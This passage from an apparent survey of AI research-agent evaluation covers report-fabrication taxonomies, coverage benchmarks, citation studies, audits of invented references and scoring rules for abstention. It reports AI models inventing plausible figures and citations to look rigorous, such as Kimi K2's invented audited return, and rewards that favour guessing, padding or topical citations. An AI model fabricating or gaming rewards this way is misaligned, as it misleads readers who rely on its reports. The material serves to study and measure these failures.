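Zhang and colleagues also tried to classify what goes wrong in research reports. Seven specialists rewrote the DeepResearch Bench tasks to be more demanding, and the team collected about 1,000 reports. Five language models from different companies read the records of nine systems and labelled each failure, starting without a list of errors and adding a new label when no existing one fitted. The researchers then merged similar labels and dropped rare ones, which left 51. Three experts separately classified samples of 24 or 54 records, discussed their disagreements and refined the scheme into 14 categories, grouped under reasoning, retrieval and generation. Another 36 records, from two systems not used earlier, produced no new category.

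The most common category, at 18.95% of all recorded failures, is *strategic content fabrication*. Zhang and colleagues use the term for invented methods, figures or case studies that sound plausible and imitate scholarly work, so that the report looks more trustworthy than it is. Failure to gather enough outside information came next, at 16.30%. These percentages are shares of failures, not the proportion of reports that contain a fabrication.

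In one example, Kimi K2, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote an essay comparing three well-known investors. It stated that the family fund of one of them, Duan Yongping, had an audited annual return of 30.2% from 2003 to 2023, and that Duan had built a $60 million holding in Apple within six weeks. Zhang and colleagues judged that these details were probably invented, because such figures for a private investor are not generally public. The decimal point makes the return look as if it came from an auditor's report.

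The study covered most kinds of research agent available in late 2025. Besides Kimi K2, the commercial systems were Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, o3 and o4-mini Deep Research, and Perplexity Deep Research. The open models were WebThinker, AFM, MiroThinker and Tongyi-DeepResearch, and the frameworks, which coordinate other models, were MiroFlow, OWL and OpenManus.

Kimi K2 had the second-highest quality score, 48.3 against Gemini's 51.0, and passed more of the tasks' checklist items (66.6% against 63.0%). Zhang and colleagues published failure counts only after converting them with a cosine formula. Reversing the formula gives 87 generation failures for Kimi K2 over the 100 tasks and 29 for Gemini. Generation failures include repetition and poor organisation as well as fabrication, so not all of the 87 are fabrications.

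The 18.95% is uncertain for two reasons. First, the study reports how well human experts and the AI classifier agreed on the three broad groups, but not on the 14 categories. Agreement on the groups was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to Cohen's kappa) of 0.82 and 0.85 for the two systems checked. Second, the tasks may have encouraged fabrication. One required interviews with five to eight industry experts, which an agent that can only search the web can't conduct, so it has to say so or make something up. Another asked for a research paper of at least 6,000 words with methodology and results sections and at least 30 peer-reviewed references.

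Zhang and colleagues don't show that the way developers score reports caused the fabrication. They suggest that a model without the necessary data "prioritizes the appearance of rigor and completeness", which would fit that explanation, but they offer this to explain the Kimi K2 essay and did not test it. They didn't train any agents, so they can't compare ones trained on different scores. They did find that fabrication tends to occur with poor retrieval, which suggests that missing information is at least part of the cause. The word "strategic" implies a plan, but a finished report can't show whether there was one.

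A proper test would train two copies of the same agent, one on a rubric that rewards interviews, data and references, and the other on a score that also penalises unsupported ones, and then count each copy's fabrications. The medical experiments in the last section come closest. Factual errors increased as a model learned to satisfy a rubric, but the model was answering patients' questions without web search.

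### Scoring what experts would cover

Two benchmarks from late 2026 replace general criteria about structure and tone with detailed lists of what a knowledgeable report would contain. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds its lists from Wikipedia. It starts from two articles in each of 24 subject areas and follows links up to three steps out, producing a tree of about 1,500 entries for each starting article. Claude Opus 4.8 selects sets of ten branches from each tree and, for each set, writes a research request and one criterion for every link. The agent being tested sees only the request. The benchmark has 144 requests and 44,102 criteria, about 306 per request.

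*Breadth* measures how many of the ten branches in the tree of criteria a report covers, and *depth* measures how far it follows a chain of connected facts within them. The overall score is the square root of breadth times depth, so a report with 90% breadth and 10% depth gets 30%, where an ordinary average would give it 50%. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the 16 agents, at 57.0%.

These scores agree well with expert opinion. Three experts rated 72 of the reports, and the average within-task rank correlation with their overall ratings was 0.83 for the benchmark's score, compared with 0.60 for a count of satisfied criteria.

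Results still depend on the source and on the model that writes the criteria. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% when it searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The two setups differed in other ways too, but some of the gain may have come from searching the same encyclopedia that supplied the criteria. When Huang and colleagues had a different model, Kimi K2.6, build the trees and criteria for ten cases, Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6.

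Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, start instead from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports by professional analysts. They sort the reports into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate, and look for questions that analysts keep asking within a type. One is what gives a producer an advantage over its competitors and whether it can last. To get full credit, a report must name the advantage with checkable figures, compare the company with named competitors, and discuss what could erode its position. A report that gives only an industry average gets no credit for the comparison.

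This design solves a problem with grading against a single expert report. The typical analyst's report covered only 54% of the questions that are standard for its type. When Wang and colleagues graded agents using only the questions found in one report per task, the agents' ranking changed considerably.

They also tested whether padding raises scores. Adding 40% more text, either irrelevant or repeated, to 30 reports had no detectable effect, though with so few reports they can rule out only gains of more than about three points. Deleting the passages that answered a question cut the score for that question from 0.64 to 0.21. These are good signs, but longer reports did score higher in general, and the researchers did not test on-topic padding that adds no information, which is the kind a model would be most likely to write.

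Neither benchmark measures a report's overall accuracy. In DRBench Pro, a report that covers every link in the tree loses no points for also making 50 false claims about other things. Wang and colleagues state that their completeness score does not assess factual or inferential correctness. They tried to assess the quality of the arguments separately by having two AI judges apply ten general rules about flaws in facts, evidence and reasoning. The judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71 on whether a report contains a required element, but the median across the ten rules was 0.16, which is not much better than chance.

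That gap helps explain why so many benchmarks score whether a report includes certain content. Designers want results that don't change when they replace the judge, and judges agree far more on whether a report includes a comparison with competitors than on whether the comparison is sound. Wang and colleagues point out that the rules didn't define terms like "overstated" and that the judges ran at different settings, so more precise rules might narrow the gap.

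Existing benchmarks also don't check which criteria an agent chose for its judgements, as Sharma and Suchdev (2026) point out in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*. They asked two agents to compare Microsoft and Alphabet with special attention to growth. In the reports that named a stronger company, the agent built on an OpenAI model weighed growth against risk and favoured Microsoft, while the one built on an Anthropic model judged by the speed of growth and favoured Alphabet.

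### What an expert report is for

A good reply to much of this criticism is that a reader who pays for an expert report wants more than true statements. Wang and colleagues argue that listing the relevant facts is not the same as doing the analysis. In their example, a report on an oil producer could correctly list its output, reserves and costs and still not tell an investor whether the company is better than its competitors. Huang and colleagues add that factuality checks "cannot penalize omitted knowledge". A report consisting of one correct sentence would get a perfect score if it were graded only on its share of true claims. A medical report that leaves out the main risk of a drug may do more harm than one that gets a date wrong.

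Grading structure can be defended in a similar way, since a clear layout probably helps readers even more in a 20-page document than in a short answer. Giving 2 of 73 points for a three-part structure is not excessive.

The reply justifies scoring structure and coverage, but it doesn't justify adding those scores to accuracy, which lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. In Han and colleagues' average, a model that can't look anything up scores almost as high as an agent that can, because its format and structure are good. Publishing the scores separately, as Chen and colleagues do, is safer because a user who needs reliable figures can ignore the presentation scores.

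Wang and colleagues propose two ways of using completeness and validity together once both are reliable. One is to call an agent better than another only if it is at least as good on both and strictly better on one. The other is to give credit for a required element only if the passage that supplies it has no established flaw, so a competitor comparison that relies on a wrong calculation would earn nothing. This second approach requires judges that find flaws reliably. The two judges agreed most on calculation errors, but even there one flagged 3,030 answers and the other 1,194, with only 898 flagged by both.

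## Citations and what they support

A reference is the only format feature that lets a reader check a claim without trusting the writer. It is also easy to imitate, because a language model learns early in pretraining what references look like. A model can write one in a few dozen tokens, but checking it takes far more work, since somebody has to find the source and read enough of it to see whether it supports the claim.

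### Three ways a reference can fail

A cited work may not exist, as with one of the two works cited in solder answer B. Searching the main databases is usually enough to check whether it does.

A cited work may exist but not support the claim. Suppose B also cites the solder database by Siewert and colleagues for the claim that tin-lead solder melts at 217 °C. The database is real and contains the number 217, but for a lead-free solder. A reader who searches it for "217" will find the figure, and will notice the mistake only by checking which alloy it belongs to.

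The cited work may also support the claim but have played no part in producing it. A model can write a sentence from memory and then look for a page that agrees. People who know their subject often work this way, and it is harmless if the model would change the sentence when the sources disagreed. But a search for agreement can find support for almost anything. A model that wrongly gives the melting point as 176 °C from memory could search for that number and cite the eFunda page that gives it, without ever retrieving the many publications that give 183 °C. The citation would pass the "according to" test, but the claim would be false. The finished text can't reveal this, so detecting it takes a log of what the system searched for and when it wrote each sentence.

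### What voters reward

Chatbot Arena has a separate section for models that search the web and link to their sources. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 12,652 votes cast there between March and May 2025 by users in 136 countries. They added citation features to the Bradley–Terry formula, much as style control adds length and headings. The coefficient for the number of citations was positive (0.209), so voters tended to choose the answer with more citations.

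The researchers then had a language model split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims, read the page cited for each claim, and label the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Between two otherwise equal answers, a one-unit lead in supporting citations on the study's normalised scale therefore raises the chance of winning from 50% to 57.2%, and the same lead in irrelevant citations raises it to 56.7%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

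A reward model that learned these coefficients would score a citation that supports its claim almost the same as one that is only on the same general topic. Finding a supporting page takes more searching, so a language model trained on that reward would have little reason to do the extra work.

The votes don't prove that people preferred answers because of the irrelevant links. Systems that read more web pages also cite more of them, and their answers may be better for other reasons. One of Perplexity's models won 63.9% of its comparisons with a large amount of search material and 57.6% with a medium amount. The "irrelevant" label also covers near misses, such as a claim that goes slightly beyond what the page says, and a voter might reasonably like an answer with several of those. A cleaner test would compare two copies of the same answer, one with irrelevant links added.

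In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a different result when the voters were researchers. Their platform uses the same kind of vote for questions about scientific literature, and in its first phase 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, cast more than 20,000 votes. The coefficient was +0.155 for supporting citations, −0.154 for irrelevant or contradicting ones, and only 0.039 for the number of citations.

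Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons in August 2026 and separated the number of citations from their variety. They measured variety by entropy,

−Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2 bits. One that cites a single paper three times and another paper once also has four citations but scores only 0.81. When an answer's lead in variety rose by one standard deviation, its chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points. The same increase in its lead in the number of citations lowered the chance by 3.5 points.

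The negative effect of the number of citations seems to conflict with the small positive effect that SciArena reports, although both come from largely the same votes. A likely reason is that answers with more citations usually cite more sources too. Once the analysis holds the variety of sources fixed, the extra citations are mostly repeats of the same few papers, which clutter the text without adding evidence.

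Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a much smaller dataset of 169 comparisons judged by PhD-level annotators. They could also count mismatches in this dataset, such as a "[7]" in the text with no seventh entry in the reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points.

### Why the two groups of voters differ

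The platforms differ in several ways, and nobody has tested those differences separately. Most obviously, SciArena's voters were researchers who had an hour of training and judged questions in fields they knew, while Search Arena let any visitor vote.

The questions also differ. Search Arena users asked for a specific fact in only 19.3% of prompts, and in most of the others they asked for a recommendation, analysis or guidance. A link that is only loosely related to the sentence may matter little to someone choosing a laptop, but an answer is useless to a researcher asking what is known about large RNA molecules if the cited paper doesn't contain the stated result.

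SciArena also removes some of the clues that voters might otherwise use. Both models receive the same 30 passages from the literature, so a longer list of citations doesn't indicate a more thorough search. A program then converts the answers to plain text in a common format. Length had a coefficient of 0.141 on SciArena, compared with 0.33 on Search Arena.

Differences in measurement may explain part of the gap. SciArena counts irrelevant and contradicting citations together, while Search Arena counts them separately, so researchers could be penalizing contradicting citations and ignoring irrelevant ones. In both studies, a language model labelled the citations.

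AI judges are a cheaper substitute for expert voters, but they react to references differently. Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four open models, none of which could open the cited works. On SciArena, a one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of references raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the AI judges, compared with 1.8 points with the researchers. On ResearchQA, none of the models penalized mismatches as strongly as people did.

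In a further test, the researchers damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair and left the answer's text unchanged. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered every judge's preference for the answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Random wrong years in the past lowered it more than impossible years in the future. The researchers also swapped the links between references so that each title led to the wrong page, which is the worst of these faults for a reader who wants to check a claim. This lowered preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the four judges.

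### How often research agents cite correctly

Voters' indifference would matter less if the systems nearly always cited correctly. DeepTRACE, a 2025 audit of search chatbots and research agents, found that 40% to 80% of citations, depending on the system, pointed to a source that supported the sentence.

Chen and colleagues more recently measured the share of *claims* that a cited source supports, and found it was between 28.8% and 56.4% for the first drafts of four research agents. This share can differ widely from citation accuracy for the same text. If a report makes 20 claims, cites a source for 10 of them and gets 7 of those citations right, its citation accuracy is 70%, but only 35% of its claims are supported by a source. An agent can raise its citation accuracy by citing only where it is sure, but it can raise the share of supported claims only by finding support for more of what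 it writes.

Neither number separates invented works from real works that don't support the claim, although an invented study is one form of what Zhang and colleagues call strategic content fabrication. The best counts of invented works come from published papers.

### Two audits of the scientific literature

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. It covered about 2.5 million papers, dated January 2023 to February 2026, in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes the method. A program extracted 125.6 million references and kept the 97.1 million that had a DOI or a PubMed number, which are permanent identifiers for articles. It looked up each identifier and compared the record with the reference as printed. If the two didn't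 match, it searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A language model and human reviewers then screened the references whose titles it couldn't find.

An AI-assisted audit of medical articles confirmed 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Some of the fabricated references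 had already spread to other articles.

The other audit, also from May 2026, is by a group at Cornell, Berkeley and other universities that has no connection with SciArena. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers. The papers came from a 10% sample of PubMed Central and from three servers for papers that have not been peer reviewed: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

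Zhao and colleagues searched for every title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that weren't academic works, such as news articles, and cleaned up badly extracted titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. A Google Scholar search reduced it further. Some real works always remain unmatched because no database lists them or because software garbled their titles, so the researchers did not label any individual reference as fabricated. Instead, they measured the stable unmatched share from before language models came into wide use and used any later rise above it to estimate the number of invented references.

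By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. That came to about 12,700 invented references that month, 8,140 of them in PubMed Central. Assuming the trend continued to December, the total for 2025 would be 146,932.

### Why the counts are so far apart

The audits cover different collections, but that explains little of the gap, because their figures for PubMed Central also differ. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample average 51 references, so a rate of 0.27% means about 14 invented references per 100 papers. The *Lancet* figures for 2025 come to roughly 0.3 per 100 papers, less than a fortieth of that rate.

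Much of the difference probably comes from the 28.5 million references that the *Lancet* team excluded because they had no identifier. A work that doesn't exist has no identifier, so a reference to it can enter the *Lancet* count only if it carries another article's identifier, perhaps because a model made up a number that happened to be in use. Invented references are therefore likely to be concentrated among the excluded ones. The excluded references make up 23% of all references, so if about 1.2% of them were invented, that alone would produce an overall rate of 0.27%.

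The *Lancet* count is a minimum because it includes only references that the team had good reason to call fabricated. According to *Practical Neurology*, the researchers estimated how many of the references they flagged were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones they missed.

Zhao and colleagues' total is an estimate. It would be too high if authors had begun to cite more works that databases don't list, since the method would count the increase as invention. The method checks only titles, so the total would be too low if models often attach false authors or journals to real titles. It also accepts a title if several papers on Google Scholar cite it consistently, so an invented reference that enough authors have copied counts as real. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only in other papers' reference lists.

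Smaller audits that checked cases by hand or covered a single field also found an increase in invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports that the number of papers with invented references at the main computational-linguistics conferences rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28% of papers) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 invented references in 14 papers. The field's largest conference had 3 invented references in its 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

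### The link to language models

Both audits show invented references rising most steeply from mid-2024, when many researchers were already using chatbots. This timing is consistent with chatbots contributing to the rise. On arXiv, Zhao and colleagues estimated language model use from the wording of abstracts. Subfields with more estimated use had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers.

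The rise in unmatched references is spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few fraudulent ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references, up to 10%, grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half their references unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. That is what one would expect if many authors asked a model for references and kept most of its suggestions without looking them up. Senior authors on affected arXiv papers had also published 62% less before 2023 than those on comparable papers, and less experienced researchers are less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar.

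The invented references look like a model's guesses too. When the named authors were real people, they had 69% more publications than authors of genuine references from the same month and field. Prominent names appear beside many titles in training data, so a model is more likely to put them beside a title that doesn't exist.

These findings don't show why any particular reference was fabricated. The *Lancet* team lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made papers) as other possible causes, and authors invented references before chatbots existed. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Wording that suggests a model wrote the abstract doesn't show that it supplied the references. The steepest rise came about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, although researchers were already using it for writing in early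 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later rise reflects tools that search the web and add citations automatically, but didn't test this.

### Checking that references exist

Editors and moderators stop only some invented references. In 30,981 papers that arXiv's moderators had rejected, Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of invented references had reached 2.2% by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. But they estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got through. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv papers that had unmatched references with the versions journals later published, and 85.3% of the invented references remained.

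Software can do this check much faster than people. It extracts each reference from a paper and looks for a matching record in several databases. Badalova and Mayr tried five free tools on 104 references that they had verified by hand, 33 of which had a serious fault such as a wrong title, the wrong authors or a DOI that led nowhere:

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
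|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged half of the sound ones. False alarms matter more in practice than in this test, where almost a third of the references were faulty. Zhao and colleagues estimate a rate equivalent to 39 invented references in every 10,000 on arXiv. With the error rates in the table, RefChecker would catch 38 of them and also flag about 5,000 sound references, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be for an invented work. The three test documents may have been unusually hard to read automatically, and the error rates could be much lower on cleaner files. But somebody still has to check every flag, and the computing-education researchers could confirm 30 of the 464 suspicious references they began with.

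The software itself costs very little. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, 2026) puts the cost of scanning one conference with RefChecker at about four cents per paper. arXiv received 42,000 papers in October 2026, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026), and scanning them all at that price would cost about $1,700.

### arXiv's sanctions

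arXiv, which relies on volunteer moderators, has turned to penalties. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. His examples, as 404 Media quotes them, are invented references, comments that the model addressed to the author, and a note that the numbers in a table are only illustrative. arXiv allows authors to use language models but holds them responsible for the result.

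CERN Courier (2026) interviewed arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, about how this works. A detection program picks out suspect papers, and readers can report ones it missed. After the year, an author can ask to return, but arXiv will often require peer-reviewed papers, typically three, before it lifts the restriction. Co-authors who agreed to be listed normally share responsibility. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves it to the group to find and punish the person who submitted the paper.

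Research-integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). The number of papers had nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, so in October arXiv also limited each author to two submissions a month (Gault, 2026). By then, moderators were complaining about dense, model-written papers that add little to their field, as well as invented references. Submissions still rose in the first month of the limit, and it is too early to know whether either rule has reduced the number of invented references.

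A ban needs strong evidence, so it suits cases where a cited work doesn't exist, since an accused author can refute the charge by producing the work. It is much harder to apply when a real paper is cited for something it doesn't show, because the author can claim to have read it differently. Zhao and colleagues consider this second problem more common and say that reliable ways to detect it are still under development.

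Checking only whether cited works exist could make this problem worse, because a model rewarded for references that match a database can earn the reward by citing real works on roughly the right topic, whether or not they support its claims. Such a checker would pass solder answer B's misleading reference to the database of Siewert and colleagues, since the title, authors and year are correct. A match in a database also doesn't make the cited work reliable. The fake papers about bixonimania did exist, so a checker would have passed the journal article that cited one.

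## Measuring and rewarding factual accuracy directly

Checking whether a claim is true requires comparing it with something outside the text. The easiest comparison is with an answer key, as in SimpleQA, OpenAI's widely used set of 4,326 short factual questions. A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or *abstain* (say that it doesn't know), and the scoring rule determines which scores higher.

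### Guessing and abstaining

Suppose a model's best answer for the melting point of tin-lead solder is 183 °C, and it has a probability *p* = 0.6 of being right. Right-or-wrong scoring gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The guess earns 0.6 points on average, and guessing would still score higher on average than "I don't know" at any *p* above 0, even 0.01.

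Now suppose the test deducts *c*/(1 − *c*) points for a wrong answer, where the designers choose *c* between 0 and 1. The guess is then worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*/(1 − *c*) = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*. With *c* = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point and the guess is worth 0.2, so the model should answer. With *c* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points and the guess is worth −0.6, so it should abstain.

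The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose two models each know the answers to 40 of 100 questions and have a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first guesses on the remaining 60 and on average gets 12 right and 48 wrong, while the second abstains on all 60. Right-or-wrong scoring puts the first model ahead, 52 to 40, but subtracting 1 point for each wrong answer puts the second ahead, 40 to 4.

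Kalai and colleagues, who proved the lower bound on pretraining errors, also surveyed ten popular benchmarks in 2025. Nine, including GPQA and the programming benchmark SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI judge grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a "fair" answer containing invented facts. Some exams for people deduct points for errors, as the American SAT once did, and candidates know the penalty in advance. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to do the same and to state in each question how confident a model should be before answering.

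Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried this out in a later study, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), using SimpleQA and four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers compared each model with a more cautious version of itself, which wrote two independent answers and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. When the questions included no information about scoring, the cautious versions made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put them lower.

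The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The cautious version of every model now scored higher than the ordinary version at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, the cautious versions picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four ordinary models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered, even though each question stated the penalty.

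### Rescoring old results

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, applied penalties to SimpleQA results that OpenAI had published for eight models in 2024. These are four of them, with a line for a program that always abstains:

| Model | No answer | Correct | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 9.2% | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
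| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.0% | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Always "I don't know" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o ranked second of the eight models by accuracy and sixth with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first, although it answered barely one question in twenty correctly. A penalized score should therefore appear with the share of questions the model answered, or readers may mistake a model that answers very few questions for a well-informed one.

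Ravikumar describes two newer benchmarks that do this. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, deducts as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one. When the company introduced it in late 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The FACTS leaderboard reports both how often a model hedges and how often it is right.

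Scoring penalties can't correct a faulty answer key. Ravikumar cites a check of MMLU that found errors in about 6.5% of its questions. On those questions, a model loses the point whether it abstains or gives the true answer.

Short-answer scores also depend on a model's manner of answering. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a Qwen model that normally reasons at length before answering and made its reasoning start with the first three tokens of a sibling model's direct answer, too few to give the answer away. Accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 18.9% to 20.7%, and the average response shrank from 1,255 tokens to 891. The researchers did not change the model's parameters, so it must already have been able to reach the additional correct answers.

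### Teaching a model when to abstain

A developer can train a model to abstain, or leave the model unchanged and train a separate program to decide which of its answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* A correct answer earned 1 − *c*, a wrong one lost *c*, and an abstention earned 0. This scoring leads to the same rule as before, to answer only if *p* is greater than *c*.

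To build the separate program, the researchers had the model write four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, then trained a copy of the model to predict which answers were right. They compared it with a simpler filter that asks the original model whether its answer is true and adjusts the model's confidence to match past results. On new TriviaQA questions, the trained program showed a larger share of answers than the filter (30.9% against 20.2%), and a smaller share of those were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%).

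It did not carry over well to a second set of questions, drawn from Natural Questions, where it beat the filter but still scored worse than always abstaining. Training the model itself by reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain on either set. That part of the study used only 504 training questions, so a larger run might have done better.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

An answer key is no help with a request such as "tell me a bio of Mindy Smith", which has many good answers. For these, researchers use *claim-level checking*, which tests each claim in an answer separately. The best-known method is FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 for biographies. It works in four steps:

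1. Split. A language model breaks the answer into claims that each state a single fact.
2. Search. A program looks for passages about each claim in a collection of sources, such as Wikipedia.
3. Judge. A language model decides whether the passages support the claim.
4. Average. The score is *S*/*T*, the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. Researchers call this *factual precision*.

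Two successors from 2024 changed the first two steps. SAFE works on any subject, rewrites vague references such as "he" so that each claim makes sense alone, and removes claims that aren't relevant to the question. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, uses neighbouring sentences to interpret them, and searches the web instead of Wikipedia. It omits the relevance check because its developers found that SAFE's check also removed many claims worth verifying.

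Answer A to the solder question ("183 °C") scores 1/1, and answer B, with 217 °C and four true claims out of six, scores 4/6. This ranks them correctly, and formatting doesn't affect the scores. But the average gives the solder's melting point, which the user asked for, the same weight as the melting point of pure lead. If B had the right melting point for the solder and a false one for lead, it would still get 4/6.

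Precision also doesn't penalize omissions. A common remedy is to set a number *K* of claims that a full answer should contain and calculate *recall* as *S*/*K*, capped at 1. The final score, F1@*K*, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With *K* = 4, answer A has a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. Answer B has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80, so it ranks above A even though it gives the wrong melting point.

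The value of *K* is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers often set it to the median number of claims in their collected answers, so *K* changes when they add a model to the comparison. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that such changes could shift F1@*K* by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

They also collected examples of claims that VeriScore wrongly rewards. It extracted bare song titles from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith and marked them as supported. It counted near-duplicates separately, such as two statements that the same woman was a community leader. It also accepted general statements that don't answer the question. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers design gardens and consider the climate.

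Removing supported but irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, a set of varied requests for information. These figures are probably too high, because the language model that labelled claims as irrelevant often removed good ones.

### How reliable the checks are

Two of the researchers judged 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Both thought 24 of them were not claims. When the two agreed, VeriScore gave the same verdict 84% of the time. It was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A high score is therefore more reliable than a low one, and the method is most likely to reject true claims that few web pages mention.

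People aren't a perfect standard either. The two researchers agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and their Cohen's kappa was only 0.50.

The first step, extracting claims, can also give different results when repeated. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time.

The choice of sources mattered more than the choice of model. When the researchers rechecked claims from biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote full answers. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web pages supported. A checker treats claims that its sources don't mention as false, so a narrow collection lowers the score of a well-informed answer. A faulty collection, such as one with only eFunda's page on solder, would also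 make the checker accept false claims.

### Rewarding supported claims

If a program can check claims automatically, developers can use its score as a reward. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta used VeriScore this way in a method now known as FactGRPO. The reward for an answer is

*S*/(1 + *T*) + λ log(1 + *S*) + μ*w*.

*S* is again the number of supported claims, and *T* is the number of all claims that VeriScore extracts. The 1 in the denominator only prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second term rewards detail. In the third term, *w* is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The researchers' main version has λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so nearly all of the reward comes from the first term.

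The 1 in the denominator changes what the reward favours. Answer A gets 1/2 = 0.50 and answer B gets 4/7 = 0.57, so B scores higher despite its two false claims. If A adds nine true but irrelevant claims, such as facts about the history of tin mining, it gets 10/11 = 0.91. The third term adds at most 0.1, so B reaches only 0.67 even if the judge prefers it and dislikes A's padding.

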